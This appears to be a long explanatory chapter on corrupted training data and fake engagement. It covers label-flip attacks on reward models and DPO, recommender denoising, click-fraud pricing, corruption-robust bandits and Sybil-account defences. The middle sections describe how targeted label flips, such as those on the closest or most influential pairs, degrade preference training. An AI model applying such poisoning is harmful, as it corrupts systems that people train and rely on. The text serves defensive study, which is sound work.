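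For yes-or-no labels, these robust averages help much less, because a fabricated "satisfied" has the same value as a genuine one. Robust averages protect against a few extreme values, but a seller of fake engagement usually delivers many plausible ones. If the platform trims 10 per cent from each end of both sets of labels, 500 of A's remaining 800 are satisfied. After the 101 chosen flips, B has 501 and still wins.

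### Random and targeted errors in experiments

Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, compared the effects of random and targeted label errors on reward models, which learn from human judgements to score a language model's answers. The training data were 160,800 pairs of answers, each labelled with the one a person preferred. Wu swapped some of the labels and trained two models, with 86 million and 2 billion parameters. Careless workers or people who vote dishonestly on chatbot answers could cause such swaps.

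With 10 per cent of labels swapped at random, the smaller model's accuracy on clean test pairs fell by only 0.9 percentage points. It fell by 2.5 points at 20 per cent, 4.5 at 30 per cent and 17.4 at 50 per cent, where the model was guessing. The *margin*, the average difference between the scores of the preferred and rejected answers, shrank much faster. The smaller model's margin halved with about 16 per cent of labels swapped, and the larger model's with 33 per cent.

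Random swaps in the labels can shrink a model's margin without changing its accuracy. Suppose 90 per cent of people prefer one answer to another. These models calculate the margin as the logarithm of the odds, which is $\ln(0.9/0.1) = 2.20$. If 20 per cent of the labels are swapped at random, the recorded share falls to 74 per cent and the margin to 1.05. The model still ranks the better answer first, so its accuracy doesn't change, but it has lost more than half of the margin.

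The lost margin made the reward models worse at choosing answers. Wu used each model to pick the best of up to 64 answers to each of 200 prompts, then scored the choices with a model trained on the original labels. The benefit over a random choice shrank as corruption increased and disappeared at 50 per cent. The corrupted models' own scores still rose with the number of answers available, so their choices appeared to be improving.

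Wu then swapped 30 per cent of the labels in three different ways and counted how often the smaller model changed its preference on test pairs:

| Which 30% of pairs had swapped labels | Test preferences that changed |
|---|---|
| Random pairs | 20% |
| Pairs with the largest margins | 23% |
| Pairs with the smallest margins | 40% |

Swapping the closest pairs did almost as much damage as swapping half of all labels at random, which changed 44 per cent of preferences. Wu's explanation is that a reward model learns most from close pairs, because it already ranks the clear ones correctly. This can't be the whole explanation, since a clear pair with a swapped label also produces a large correction during training. Both models were small by current standards, and the larger one tolerated more random swaps.

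#### When chosen errors do less harm

Li, Kethireddy and Das (2026), in *Evaluating Feature Dependent Noise in Preference-based Reinforcement Learning*, trained simulated robots from comparisons of pairs of movements. They made 10 to 40 per cent of the labels wrong and used a learning method that filters out labels that disagree strongly with its model's predictions. To create adversarial errors that would evade this filter, they flipped the labels whose wrong version was closest to the model's prediction. The table gives the robots' final scores with 30 per cent of labels wrong. Higher scores are better.

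| Task | Random errors | Adversarial errors |
|---|---|---|
| Walker | 363 | 550 |
| HalfCheetah | 473 | 408 |
| Quadruped | 313 | 85 |
| Sweep Into | 1,718 | 87 |
| Hammer | 2,391 | 814 |
| Button Press | 2,782 | 714 |

Across six tasks and four error rates, adversarial errors gave a lower average score than random errors in 19 of 24 comparisons. In Walker, however, they were less harmful at every rate. Some of the 19 differences are small compared with the variation between runs. On HalfCheetah with 20 per cent of labels wrong, for example, the average scores were 531 for adversarial errors and 555 for random errors, with standard deviations above 70.

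The Walker result means that this attack was a poor one for that task, not that random errors can be worse than the worst chosen ones, since an adversary can always imitate random errors. Errors that agree with the model's predictions get past the filter, but they may also have little effect on what the model learns. The experiment therefore probably understates what a better attacker could do, even though this one had the unrealistic advantage of knowing all the correct labels.

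Errors that depend on the item can also be less harmful than random ones. In the same study, a small vision-language model compared images of a pole balancing on a cart and gave the wrong label 46 per cent of the time. The controller trained on these labels scored −201, while random errors at the same rate gave −2,237. Most of the model's mistakes were on pairs of nearly identical images, so the controller still learned to avoid clearly bad positions. Li, Kethireddy and Das found that errors did more harm on pairs with nearly equal predicted scores, except in Walker. This fits Wu's result and suggests that the model's uncertainty matters more than whether two items look alike.

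Afsharrad, Zhou and colleagues (2026) provide a more extreme case in *Beyond Binary Preferences*. They trained reward models on labels with seven levels, from "significantly worse" to "significantly better". When they shifted every label by one level, the average benchmark score barely changed, because their method learns where the boundaries between levels lie. Replacing labels at random did more damage, though the model still learned something useful with half of them replaced. Even when every label is wrong, the errors can be almost harmless if they follow a pattern the model can learn.

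Patterned errors are dangerous if the training method assumes the wrong pattern. Xu and colleagues flipped preference labels according to features such as answer length. When 40 per cent of labels were flipped, the accuracy of one method that corrects for a single flip rate across all pairs fell from 70 to 48 per cent, slightly below chance. Patterned flips all push the model in the same direction, whereas random flips of similar pairs partly cancel out. Their own method avoids most of this loss by estimating a separate flip rate for each pair.

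### What an accuracy check can miss

Lam and Riedl's attack hardly changed the average error because few of the predictions were for the films it promoted. Suppose a platform tests its recommender on 100,000 predictions, 100 of them for a promoted video. If accuracy on those 100 falls from 80 per cent to zero, overall accuracy falls by only 0.08 percentage points.

Accuracy also doesn't measure how wrong a prediction is. Afsharrad and colleagues compared a standard reward model, which made 433 errors on a benchmark, with their own, which made 282. The number of errors fell by 35 per cent, but the average margin of the errors, which reflects the model's confidence in its wrong answers, fell by 87 per cent, from 3.83 to 0.50.

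Wu's tests used clean labels, but a platform that tests a recommender on recent behaviour may have fake records in its test data too. Suppose 1 per cent of 100,000 test records are fake. A recommender trained on clean data predicts 60 per cent of the genuine records and none of the fake ones, so its measured accuracy is 59.4 per cent. A recommender trained on data that includes the same seller's fakes predicts all 1,000 fake records but gets 500 more genuine ones wrong. Its measured accuracy is 59.9 per cent, so the platform would prefer the corrupted version.

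Testing only on people whose behaviour the platform has verified would reveal the fall in accuracy from 60 to 59.5 per cent.

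## Learning methods that tolerate chosen errors

A platform can verify only some of its users, so its training data will usually contain fake records. Several learning methods limit how far those records can change the result, but each depends on an assumption about the attacker.

### Limits on each account

In the earlier trending-page example, the tenth video has 5,000 views and the target has 200. Suppose each of those views came from a different person. If every play counts, an attacker with 25 accounts can overtake the tenth video by playing the target 200 times from each. If the platform counts at most three plays per account, the attacker needs 1,601 accounts.

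If each account can contribute at most $L$ plays to a video's total, $k$ fake accounts can add at most $kL$. The cap is only useful if accounts are harder to get than plays. It also discards some genuine evidence. With $L = 3$, a fan who plays a video 50 times counts the same as someone who plays it three times.

Compressing large counts is gentler. If an account's $r$ plays count as $\log_2(1+r)$, one play counts as 1, three as 2 and 200 as about 7.65. The attacker then needs 628 accounts playing the target 200 times each. A devoted fan still counts for more than a casual listener, but one account's contribution has no fixed limit.

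The trimmed mean described earlier resists a limited number of extreme fake values, but it can also distort the average when every value is genuine. If nine people watch a video for two minutes and one watches for 40, the mean is 5.8 minutes, but dropping the highest and lowest values reduces it to 2.

*Differential privacy* limits how much accounts can influence any output, not just a total. Engineers normally use it to stop a published result from revealing one person's data. They add random noise so that including or excluding any one account multiplies the probability of any result by at most $e^{\varepsilon}$. Including or excluding $k$ accounts multiplies it by at most $e^{k\varepsilon}$.

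Suppose $\varepsilon$ is 0.01 and a video has a 1 per cent chance of appearing on a list. A hundred fake accounts can raise that chance to at most 2.7 per cent. With 461 accounts, the bound exceeds 100 per cent and guarantees nothing. The noise also makes view counts less accurate. If each account can add one view to one video, a standard method changes each count by 100 on average. That hardly matters for a video with 5,000 views, but it could hide most of the audience of a video with 200 views. If each account can add a view to 50 videos, the noise has to be 50 times larger.

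### Dropping records with a high loss

The limits above apply equally to all accounts. Denoising methods are instead designed to identify which records are wrong, usually from the *loss*, a measure of how badly the model predicts a record. A common loss is $-\ln \hat{y}$, where $\hat{y}$ is the probability the model assigned to the person's action. This loss is 0.11 for an action given a probability of 90 per cent and 3.0 for one given 5 per cent.

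In *Learning Robust Recommender from Noisy Implicit Feedback*, Wang, Feng and colleagues (2021) studied clicks and purchases that people later regretted, such as a book they bought and then rated below 3 out of 5. Including these records in the training data lowered recall, the share of suitable items that reached the top 20, by 22 per cent on one data set and 10 per cent on another. Early in training, these records had clearly higher losses than the good ones, but the difference disappeared as the model memorised them.

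Their method therefore acts during training. One version starts with every record, then drops a growing share of high-loss records, up to a fixed maximum. The other keeps every record but multiplies each positive record's loss by $\hat{y}^{\beta}$, so poorly predicted records have less influence. Neither version is guaranteed to withstand a chosen attack.

Dropping the records with the highest losses suits accidental errors because they seldom form a pattern. If a cooking fan opens a football video by mistake, few similar users will have made the same mistake, so the model predicts the view poorly. Coordinated fakes repeat the same pattern, so the model can predict them well. In the earlier example of a poisoned sequence model, 1,000 fake histories led from a trigger product to the target and 500 real ones led elsewhere, so the target has a probability of two-thirds and a loss of 0.41. If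 the real customers' choices were spread evenly over 50 products, each product would have a probability of 0.7 per cent and a loss of 5.0. Dropping the third of these records with the highest losses would remove every real customer and keep every fake.

Researchers have mostly designed denoising for problems other than deliberate manipulation. *Automated Data Denoising for Recommendation* (2023) separates malicious noise, such as injection attacks, from natural noise, such as human error. The *Denoising Diffusion Recommender Model* (2024) was tested with poorly rated items and randomly chosen ones, neither of which resembles a coordinated campaign.

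Genuine but unusual tastes can also produce high losses, a problem that *Hard vs. Noise* (2025) calls hard-noisy sample confusion. Zeng, Lu and Zhang (2026), in *When Recommendation Denoising Meets Popularity Bias*, point out that ordinary logs are not enough to determine the true probability that a record is reliable, so every such method relies on a guess. They prove that if niche items tend to have higher losses, giving high-loss records less weight shifts the training signal towards popular items. In an example from the review site Yelp, genuine records of niche items had higher losses than the noisy records early in training.

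Their remedy is to denoise popular items more strongly than niche ones. A record's weight becomes

$$(1 - s_i) + s_i w$$

where $w$ is the weight from ordinary denoising and $s_i$ grows from 0 to 1 with the item's popularity. This is sensible for accidental clicks, but it could help someone promoting an obscure video. Suppose $s_i$ is the square root of the item's popularity relative to the most popular item. If the target has 200 views and the leader has a million, $s_i$ is 0.014, so even a fake view that the denoiser would remove entirely keeps a weight of 0.986.

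*Personalized Denoising Implicit Feedback for Robust Recommender System* (2025) compares each record with the same user's other records, because good and bad records overlap heavily when all users are pooled. This might expose a fake view from a hijacked account, since the view could look odd beside the owner's real history. It should work less well when the attacker has invented an account's whole history to fit the target.

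### Making click fraud cancel itself out

Some methods don't try to identify fake engagement. *Click Fraud Resistant Methods for Learning Click-Through Rates* (Immorlica, Jain and colleagues, 2005) introduces one for search advertising, where a rival can click on an ad to run up the advertiser's bill.

They considered a page with one ad slot. The search company multiplies each advertiser's bid by the ad's estimated click rate, and the advertiser with the highest product wins. If the winner's estimated click rate is $\lambda$ and the runner-up's product is $p$, the winner pays $p/\lambda$ per click. A fraudulent click therefore costs the advertiser money now but also raises the estimated click rate, which makes later clicks cheaper. Whether the two effects cancel depends on how the company estimates the rate.

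They cancel if the company counts showings of the ad over a window that goes back a fixed number of clicks. In the simplest case the window goes back one click, so a click costs $p$ times the number of showings since the previous one. Suppose $p$ is one cent and real users click once in 50 showings, so that a click costs 50 cents. If a rival loads the page after 20 showings and clicks, the advertiser pays 21 cents. The next real click comes 30 showings later and costs 30 cents. The advertiser pays 51 cents in total instead of 50, and the extra cent is for the showing the rival added.

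Immorlica and colleagues prove that, for a broader class of estimates based on recent clicks, a rival's fraudulent showings and clicks raise the expected payment per showing by an amount that shrinks to zero as the number of showings grows. This holds even if the rival knows in advance when every real user will click.

Averaging over a fixed number of recent showings does not have this protection. A rival can click on every ad it loads for one stretch, then on none for the next, so that the estimate always lags behind. If a fraction $f$ of the showings are fraudulent and real users click at a rate $\lambda$, the average payment per showing becomes approximately

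$$p\left(\frac{1}{2} + \frac{1}{a}\right)\ln(1+a), \qquad a = \frac{f}{(1-f)\lambda}$$

The advertiser pays about 28 per cent more per showing when the click rate is 2 per cent and a tenth of the showings are fraudulent.

The proof assumes that the same ad keeps winning and the runner-up's product stays the same. It also covers only the bill, so fraudulent clicks still make the ad look more popular than it is. A video recommender that ranks by click rate has no price to offset that error, so it would need some other penalty that rises with each click.

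### Bandits with a corruption budget

A recommender often has to learn while choosing what to show. Researchers model this as a *bandit* problem, in which a learner repeatedly picks one of several options and sees the reward only for that one. *Regret* is the reward the learner loses by not choosing the best option every time.

A standard method tries all the options in turn and permanently drops any whose average reward is clearly below another's. This is efficient with uncorrupted data, but an attacker who corrupts a few early rounds can get the best option dropped. *Stochastic bandits robust to adversarial corruptions* (Lykouris, Mirrokni and Paes Leme, 2018) gives the example of a bot that searches for terms that trigger a rival's ad but never clicks on it.

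They define the corruption budget $C$ by taking the largest change the attacker makes to any option's reward in each round, and adding these up:

$$\sum_t \max_a |r_t(a) - r^{\text{true}}_t(a)| \le C$$

If the rewards are clicks, recorded as 0 or 1, $C$ limits the number of rounds the attacker can corrupt. The attacker can see past choices and rewards and the current probability of each choice, but not which option the learner will draw.

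If the learner knows $C$, it can widen the margin of error for each option by $C/n$, where $n$ is the number of times it has tried that option. This keeps the learner from dropping the best option, but it is slow. Suppose one video satisfies 60 per cent of viewers, another satisfies 50 per cent, and $C$ is 200. Even if nobody attacks, the learner has to show each video more than 4,000 times before it can drop the worse one. By then, it has disappointed about 400 viewers who would have liked the better video.

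The full method runs several copies of the learner, called layers, and each round it picks layer $\ell$ with a probability of about $2^{-\ell}$, so each layer acts half as often as the one before. If $C$ is 1,000, the tenth layer acts about once in 1,024 rounds and encounters about one unit of corruption on average. When a layer drops an option, all the faster layers must drop it too, so the slow layers eventually correct the fast ones if the data are corrupted. If the data are clean, the fast layers make good choices quickly.

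With $m$ options and $T$ rounds, the regret is, with probability at least $1-\delta$, at most of the order

$$\sum_{a \ne a^*} \frac{mC\log(mT/\delta) + \log T}{\Delta_a}\,\log(mT/\delta)$$

where $\Delta_a$ is the gap between option $a$ and the best option $a^*$. The learner doesn't need to know $C$, but the bound grows in proportion to it.

No method can avoid some loss of this kind. Suppose one of two videos satisfies every viewer and the other satisfies none, and the attacker makes them look identical for the first $C$ rounds. The learner's choices in those rounds are no better than chance, so about $C/2$ viewers get the wrong video. Lykouris and colleagues also prove that any learner whose regret grows only logarithmically on clean data must have a loss proportional to $C$ under some attacks.

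*Better Algorithms for Stochastic Bandits with Adversarial Corruptions* (Gupta, Koren and Talwar, 2019) improved the algorithm, again without requiring knowledge of $C$. Later work covers learners that compare options in pairs or predict rewards from features. *Cascading Bandits Robust to Adversarial Corruptions* (2025) extends the guarantees to ranked lists, using a model in which a person reads down the list and clicks the first attractive item. This model is closer to a real feed, but it doesn't cover a bot that opens a video through a direct link, because the recommender made no choice in that round.

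### Flipped preference labels

Language models also learn from people's choices. In direct preference optimisation (DPO), engineers train a model on pairs of answers to raise the probability of the preferred answer relative to the rejected one. An attacker can corrupt this training by swapping the labels on some pairs.

Xu and colleagues' method estimates a separate flip rate for each pair from the answers' lengths, how predictable their wording is, and the model's margin between them. If the estimated rate is 50 per cent, the pair has no effect on training, and above that the model may train on the opposite label. The method recovers the right preferences in theory only if its estimates are accurate. An attacker could try to choose pairs that these features don't distinguish.

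#### Trimming by possible influence

In *Robust Direct Preference Optimization under Preference Label-Flip Attacks* (October 2026), Yang, Xu and Lai remove the pairs that could do the most damage if flipped, without trying to identify which pairs were flipped.

They study a simple class of models that score answers by adding up weighted features. Let $v_i$ be the difference between the features of the two answers in pair $i$, and $\beta$ a fixed training setting. Flipping the label changes that pair's contribution to each training step by exactly $\beta v_i$, however far training has progressed. Its size, $s_i = \beta\lVert v_i\rVert$, is the same whichever answer the label favours, so engineers can calculate it before training, even from corrupted data.

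Their method, Trim-K, removes the $K$ pairs with the largest $s_i$, where $K$ must be at least the number of flips. A softer version keeps those pairs but gives them less weight. For $N$ pairs and any attack with at most $K$ flips, they prove that the average gradient, which sets the direction of each training step, differs from its clean value by at most

$$B + \frac{K\delta}{N-K}$$

Here $\delta$ is the largest $s_i$ among the remaining pairs, and $B$ is the error from discarding honest data. If training also stays within a bounded region, this limits how far the final model can move.

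The theorem doesn't show that trimming is better than doing nothing. Yang, Xu and Lai show that $B$ is at most $(K\delta + S)/N$, where $S$ is the sum of the $K$ largest values of $s_i$. But without any defence, $K$ flips can change the average gradient by at most $S/N$, which is smaller. Trimming has a better guarantee only if the true $B$ is well below its upper bound, and engineers can't measure $B$ without clean labels.

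The main experiment used 160,000 pairs of Reddit answers and flipped 30 per cent of the labels. The models were small, with 384 fixed features per answer. The table shows each model's Kullback–Leibler divergence (lower is better) from a model trained by standard DPO on clean labels, measured over 100 candidate answers.

| Training method | No flips | Random flips | Flips of the most influential pairs | Flips aimed at a target model |
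|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard DPO | 0 | 0.041 | 0.155 | 0.289 |
| Correction for random flips | 0 | 0.010 | 0.304 | 1.079 |
| Less weight for high-loss pairs | About 0 | 0.082 | 0.423 | 1.066 |
| Trim-K | 0 | 0.039 | 0.018 | 0.335 |
| Standard DPO with a penalty | 0.069 | 0.087 | 0.109 | 0.130 |
| Trim-K with a penalty | 0.069 | 0.092 | 0.080 | 0.118 |
| WDPO | 0.096 | 0.098 | 0.101 | 0.103 |

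The correction for random flips was the best method against random errors and the worst against the targeted attack, even though the researchers supplied the exact flip rate. It assumes that flips are independent and that their effects therefore cancel on average. Giving less weight to high-loss pairs did almost as badly against the attack. Once a model starts to fit the flipped labels, the honest pairs that contradict them become the high-loss pairs, as in the recommender example.

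Trim-K worked very well when the attacker flipped exactly the pairs that Trim-K removes. In the targeted attack, it removed only 42 per cent of the flipped pairs, along with many honest ones, and did slightly worse than no defence. Adding a penalty for moving far from the starting model helped much more than trimming. WDPO, which other researchers designed for data that change over time or between groups, came closest to the clean model under the targeted attack. But it was almost as far from the clean model when nobody flipped any pairs, which suggests that it was stable partly because it learned less from the labels.

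In smaller tests on three data sets with 5 per cent of labels flipped, every method with a penalty did worse than standard DPO, and the penalties reduced performance more than the flipped labels did.

#### Learning from comparisons one at a time

*Robust Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning from Corrupted Human Feedback* (Ni and Lai, 2026) studies a learner that receives new comparisons as it acts. In each of $T$ episodes, the learner tries a course of action, and a person compares the outcome with a fixed reference. An attacker sees each honest answer and can flip up to $C$ of them in total.

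Their learner caps the influence of each comparison. It calculates a score $u$, which is high when the comparison concerns features it knows little about, and gives the comparison a weight of

$$w = \min(1, \chi/u)$$

for a chosen threshold $\chi$. One flipped label can do most harm where there is little other evidence, so those comparisons count for less. The learner sets the weight before it sees the label, and $C$ flips can then add at most $\chi C$ to the error that it allows for in its estimate.

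The aim is to do well in the worst fraction $\alpha$ of outcomes instead of on average. When the learner knows how its actions affect the world, the regret is at most of the order

$$\frac{d}{\kappa}\sqrt{\frac{T}{\alpha}} + \frac{dC}{\kappa\alpha}$$

ignoring logarithms and smaller terms. There are $d$ features, and $\kappa$ is a lower limit on how strongly people's answers respond to real differences. The second term is the cost of corruption. If the learner cares about the worst fifth of outcomes instead of the average, the first term grows by a factor of about 2.2 and the second by a factor of 5.

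The tests used a small artificial problem with nine possible policies, 6,000 episodes and four kinds of attack. With 20 flips, the method's average regret was between 2,603 and 2,700, compared with 5,367 to 5,505 for a version without the weights. A learner that ignored corruption sometimes had lower regret than either, but its margin of error was too narrow, and with 80 flips it excluded the true answer in all ten trials. A designer who compared only regret might have chosen this learner, which had no valid guarantee.

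### Setting the budget

Both Trim-K and Ni and Lai's learner need an upper limit on the number of flips. If the limit is too low, the guarantee no longer holds, and if it is too high, the method discards or discounts honest data. The layered bandit doesn't need $C$ as an input, but a platform that doesn't know $C$ can't calculate how much it may be losing.

Yang, Xu and Lai tested what happens when the designer assumes the wrong corruption budget. They flipped 20 per cent of the labels, trained models with assumed budgets from zero to 32 per cent, and chose the budget whose model was closest to one trained on clean data. The guarantee applies only if the budget is at least 20 per cent, and only 15 of the 36 chosen budgets were that high, even though they were chosen using a clean model that a platform wouldn't have.

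An attack may barely change a recommender's accuracy, and the amount of fraud detected depends on the detector, so a platform can't use either measure to set its budget. *SemanticShield* (2025) reports that attacked recommenders on three data sets kept between 96 and 99.7 per cent of their original hit rate, which is how often a suitable item appears in the top 50.

An attacker can also buy enough fake views to exceed the fixed share that a method tolerates. If a platform allows for 1 per cent of 10 million views being fake, it allows for 100,000 fakes. At the 2026 retail price for YouTube views, that many would cost about $670 if the platform accepted them all.

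Even a correct budget for the whole platform does little to protect a single video. The 251 fabricated viewers who reversed the ranking of videos A and B in the earlier example would be 0.0025 per cent of 10 million records. To protect small videos, a platform would need a separate limit for each one, and a genuine surge of interest in a new video could exceed that limit too.

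## Limiting the influence of multiple fake accounts

In the trending-page example, a cap of three plays per account forced the attacker to use 1,601 accounts instead of 25. At TikTok's average verification price of $0.11, verifying all 1,601 would cost about $176. A limit on each account does little to stop an attacker when accounts are this cheap. Giving each account an equal vote has the same weakness. If 1,000 honest people vote, someone with 9,000 fake accounts can cast 90 per cent of the votes.

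### The Sybil attack

In a *Sybil attack*, one party uses many accounts to gain more influence than a single participant should have. The name comes from a book about a patient with sixteen personalities. Douceur (2002), in *The Sybil Attack*, studied the problem in peer-to-peer networks, which store copies of a file on several strangers' computers in case one fails or its owner cheats. The extra copies are useless if those computers are all the same machine.

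Douceur considers a network with no central authority to verify identities. The network could require every newcomer to solve a puzzle, but the puzzle must be easy enough for the weakest honest computer. An attacker whose machine is 1,000 times as powerful can then pass as 1,000 participants. Everyone must also solve their puzzles at the same time, or the attacker can solve one after another and collect accounts without limit. Letting members vouch for newcomers doesn't help either, because if $q$ members are enough to vouch for a newcomer, an attacker with $q$ accounts can vouch for any number of others.

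Douceur concludes that Sybil attacks are always possible in a network without a central authority, except under unrealistic assumptions. YouTube and Spotify do have a central authority, the company itself. But Yu (2011) points out in *Sybil Defenses via Social Networks* that this stops the attack only if the company can tie accounts to actual people.

### Voting rules that ignore extra accounts

A voting rule is *false-name-proof* if nobody can get a result they prefer by voting under several names. *False-Name-Proof Recommendations in Social Networks* (Brill, Conitzer and colleagues, 2016) cites earlier work showing that no reasonable rule has this property unless it uses information beyond the votes.

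A choice between two videos shows why. Let $p(a,b)$ be the chance that video A wins with $a$ votes against $b$ for video B. If A has only one supporter, that person could add $a-1$ votes under false names, so a false-name-proof rule needs $p(a,b) \le p(1,b)$. Under any sensible rule, extra votes for A don't hurt A, so $p(a,b) \ge p(1,b)$. The two must therefore be equal. The same argument applies to B, which gives

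$$p(a,b) = p(1,1)$$

whenever both videos have at least one vote. If the rule treats the videos alike, this chance is 50 per cent. The rule would have to toss a coin between a video with 999 votes and a video with one.

Brill and colleagues avoid this result by using friendships. Suppose Ana wants a rating for a film. The median of her friends' ratings is false-name-proof as long as she doesn't befriend fake accounts, but perhaps none of her friends has seen the film. A rule can instead follow a random path of friendships from Ana until it reaches someone who has rated the film. Each rater's weight is the probability that the path ends with them.

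For example, Ana is friends with Ben, who has rated the film, and with three people who haven't. Each of those three has one other friend, Carla, who has rated it. Ben's weight is 40 per cent and Carla's is 60 per cent. If Ben creates a thousand fake accounts, the paths from Ana to Carla stay the same, so Carla's weight is still 60 per cent.

Brill and colleagues prove that a weighted median is false-name-proof if nobody can reduce other people's weights by adding accounts. The raters at or below the median hold at least half of the total weight. If someone who rated above the median adds accounts, those raters keep their weight, so the median can't rise. The disadvantage is that honest people no longer have equal votes. For example, Ben and Carla are both real people, but Carla's rating has 1.5 times the weight of Ben's.

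### Attack edges and random walks

An *attack edge* is a link between an honest user's account and a fake one. An attacker can link a million fake accounts to one another with almost no effort, but an attack edge requires an honest person to accept the link.

Suppose a walk starts at a randomly chosen honest account and follows a random friendship at each step. If there are $n$ honest accounts and $g$ attack edges, the chance that a walk of $w$ steps ever crosses an attack edge is at most

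$$\frac{gw}{n}$$

With a million honest accounts, 1,000 attack edges and 20 steps, this is 2 per cent. The figure is the same whether there are a thousand fake accounts beyond those edges or a billion.

If every honest account has ten links, for example, honest accounts have 10 million link ends in total, of which only 1,000 belong to attack edges. Each step therefore has at most about a 0.01 per cent chance of leaving the honest region, which adds up to 0.2 per cent over 20 steps. The general limit is higher because it also covers networks in which some accounts have far more links than others.

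These short walks are useful only if they also reach most honest accounts. The *mixing time* of a network is the number of steps after which a walk's position hardly depends on where it started. If the honest region has a short mixing time, one that grows like $\log n$, a short walk can end at almost any honest account but seldom reaches the fakes.

### SybilLimit

*SybilLimit* (Yu, Gibbons and colleagues, 2008) uses such walks to decide which accounts to accept. Each account makes many walks and records the last link of each. An honest account accepts another account only if the two have a last link in common. If there are 10 million possible last links and each account records 10,000 at random, two honest accounts can expect to have ten in common.

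Fake accounts seldom match, because few walks cross between the honest and fake regions. The verifier also limits how many accounts it accepts through any one link, so a walk that strays into the fake region can let in only a limited number.

Yu, Gibbons and colleagues prove that, with high probability, almost every honest verifier accepts almost all honest accounts, and that the number of fakes it accepts per attack edge grows only as $\log n$. The proof assumes that the honest region is fast-mixing and that there are far fewer than $n/\log n$ attack edges. The table compares SybilLimit with its predecessor, SybilGuard, on an artificial network of a million honest accounts.

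| Method | Growth in fakes accepted per attack edge | Fakes accepted per attack edge in the test | Attack edges needed for fakes to outnumber honest accounts |
|---|---|---|---|
| SybilGuard | $\sqrt{n}\log n$ | About 2,000 | About 500 |
| SybilLimit | $\log n$ | About 10 | Nearly 100,000 |

No method that relies on mixing time can reduce the number of fakes per attack edge to zero. An attacker who adds only a few fakes behind each edge barely changes the mixing time, so the network still looks normal.

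### SumUp and Iolaus

A platform that only needs to count votes can set a tighter limit. *Sybil-Resilient Online Content Voting* (Tran, Min and colleagues, 2009) introduced SumUp, which sends each vote along friendship links to a trusted account called the collector. If each link can carry only one vote, all the fake accounts behind one attack edge can deliver only one vote between them. But a collector with ten friends could then receive only ten votes.

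SumUp therefore gives links near the collector more capacity. The collector sends tickets along its links, and each account that receives tickets keeps one and divides the rest among its links leading further away. Each of the collector's own links can carry one vote per ticket sent along it. With six tickets and two friends, for example, the collector sends three tickets along each link and can receive six votes. Every other link can carry one vote more than the number of tickets sent along it, so a link that gets no tickets can still carry one vote.

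If the collector hands out $C$ tickets and attack edges lie at random places in a well-connected network, the expected number of fake votes per attack edge is

$$1 + O\left(\frac{C}{n}\log C\right)$$

This is close to one as long as only a small share of users vote. In tests on real social networks, including those of YouTube and Flickr, SumUp counted more than 90 per cent of honest votes when less than 1 per cent of users voted. An attacker who befriends the collector can get many more fake votes counted, because links near the collector have more capacity.

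Tran and colleagues also applied SumUp to votes on the news site Digg and flagged hundreds of articles that the site had marked as popular. From a manual check of only 30 articles, they estimated that at least half of those flagged showed strong evidence of a Sybil attack (Tran, 2012, *Combating Sybil attacks in cooperative systems*). One warning sign was that more than 30 per cent of an article's voters had registered on the day it was submitted.

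*Iolaus* (Molavi Kakhki, Kliman-Silver and Mislove, 2013) extends the idea to ratings. It calculates a separate average for each person who looks up an item, and weights each rating by how much flow its author can send to that person through the network. Suppose 20 honest people give a restaurant three stars and 1,000 fake accounts behind four attack edges give it five. The ordinary average is 4.96. If each honest rating has a weight of 1 and the fake ratings have a total weight of 4, the weighted average is 3.33.

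An attacker can still gain some weight by adding accounts, but never more than the attack edges allow. Molavi Kakhki and colleagues accept this because a rule that never rewarded extra accounts would have to give almost every real user no weight. For example, a rater with links to two of the viewer's friends could be a real person or a second account belonging to either friend, so the rule would have to give that rater no weight.

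Limits on flow don't stop someone from paying many real people for ratings. Iolaus therefore also replaces each star rating with the item's rank among everything that person has rated. A paid five-star rating then has less effect if it comes from someone who has rated little else. That describes most users of Yelp, where only 15 per cent had written more than five reviews.

### SybilRank at Tuenti

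Cao, Sirivianos and colleagues (2012), in *Aiding the Detection of Fake Accounts in Large Scale Social Online Services*, used random walks to help human inspectors find fakes. They tested their method, SybilRank, at Tuenti, a Spanish social network with 11 million users. SybilRank starts by dividing a fixed amount of "trust" among accounts that the company knows are genuine. In each round, every account passes its trust on to its friends in equal shares, so that account $v$ receives

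$$T_{i+1}(v) = \sum_{u} \frac{T_i(u)}{\deg(u)}$$

where the sum covers $v$'s friends and $\deg(u)$ is the number of friends that $u$ has. SybilRank stops after about $\log n$ rounds, before much trust has crossed the attack edges. It then divides each account's trust by its number of friends and ranks the accounts.

Almost all of the 50,000 lowest-ranked accounts were fake, as were about 90 per cent of the lowest 200,000. When Tuenti's 14 inspectors relied on users' reports, only about 5 per cent of the accounts they checked were fake. Human inspection was still necessary, since about 20,000 of the 200,000 accounts did not warrant suspension. The test doesn't show how many fake accounts ranked higher.

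### When real users accept strangers

These defences work only if attack edges are scarce, but many people accept friend requests from strangers. *Uncovering Social Network Sybils in the Wild* (Yang, Wilson and colleagues, 2014) studied fake accounts on the Chinese network Renren. According to *Sybil Detection Using Latent Network Structure* (Schoenebeck, Snook and Yu, 2016), those accounts had few links to one another but many to real users.

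Suppose 1,000 fake accounts are each friends with 20 real users. Those friendships form 20,000 attack edges, the links between fake and real accounts. At ten fake accounts per edge, SybilLimit could accept about 200,000 of them. SumUp could count the votes of all 1,000.

Attack edges can also be cheap. *Íntegro* (Boshmaf, Logothetis and colleagues, 2015) cites a market where attackers could connect their fake accounts to 1,000 users for $26 or less. If those users were real, each attack edge cost less than three cents, about a quarter of the price of verifying a TikTok account.

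Íntegro predicts which real users are likely to accept friend requests from fake accounts and gives those users' links less weight. It bases the prediction on features of the real users' accounts, such as their number of friends, which attackers can't easily manipulate. In a test at Tuenti, 95 per cent of the 20,000 accounts that Íntegro ranked lowest were fake, compared with 43 per cent for SybilRank. SybilRank had done far better in its own trial, so its accuracy may depend heavily on which fakes are present.

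Facebook has records of refused friend requests as well as accepted ones, which gives it more evidence than friendships alone. *Friend or Faux* (2020) describes a method that identifies new fake accounts based on who they send requests to and how those people respond. It performed well even when an account had sent only a few requests.

Yu suggests counting only friendships with signs of real acquaintance, such as video calls or regular chats. This should make attack edges harder to create, but a video or music service may have little such evidence, since even someone who watches YouTube every day may have no friends on it.

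### Honest people on the edge of the network

A club of 100 real people with only one link between them and the rest of the network looks much like 100 fake accounts behind one attack edge (a link between a fake account and a real one). Researchers disagree about how common such groups are. Yu, Gibbons and colleagues found that random walks of 10 to 20 steps mixed well in three real networks, which suggests that such groups were rare there, but they had first removed accounts with fewer than five links. Yu acknowledges that this can remove more than half of a sparse network.

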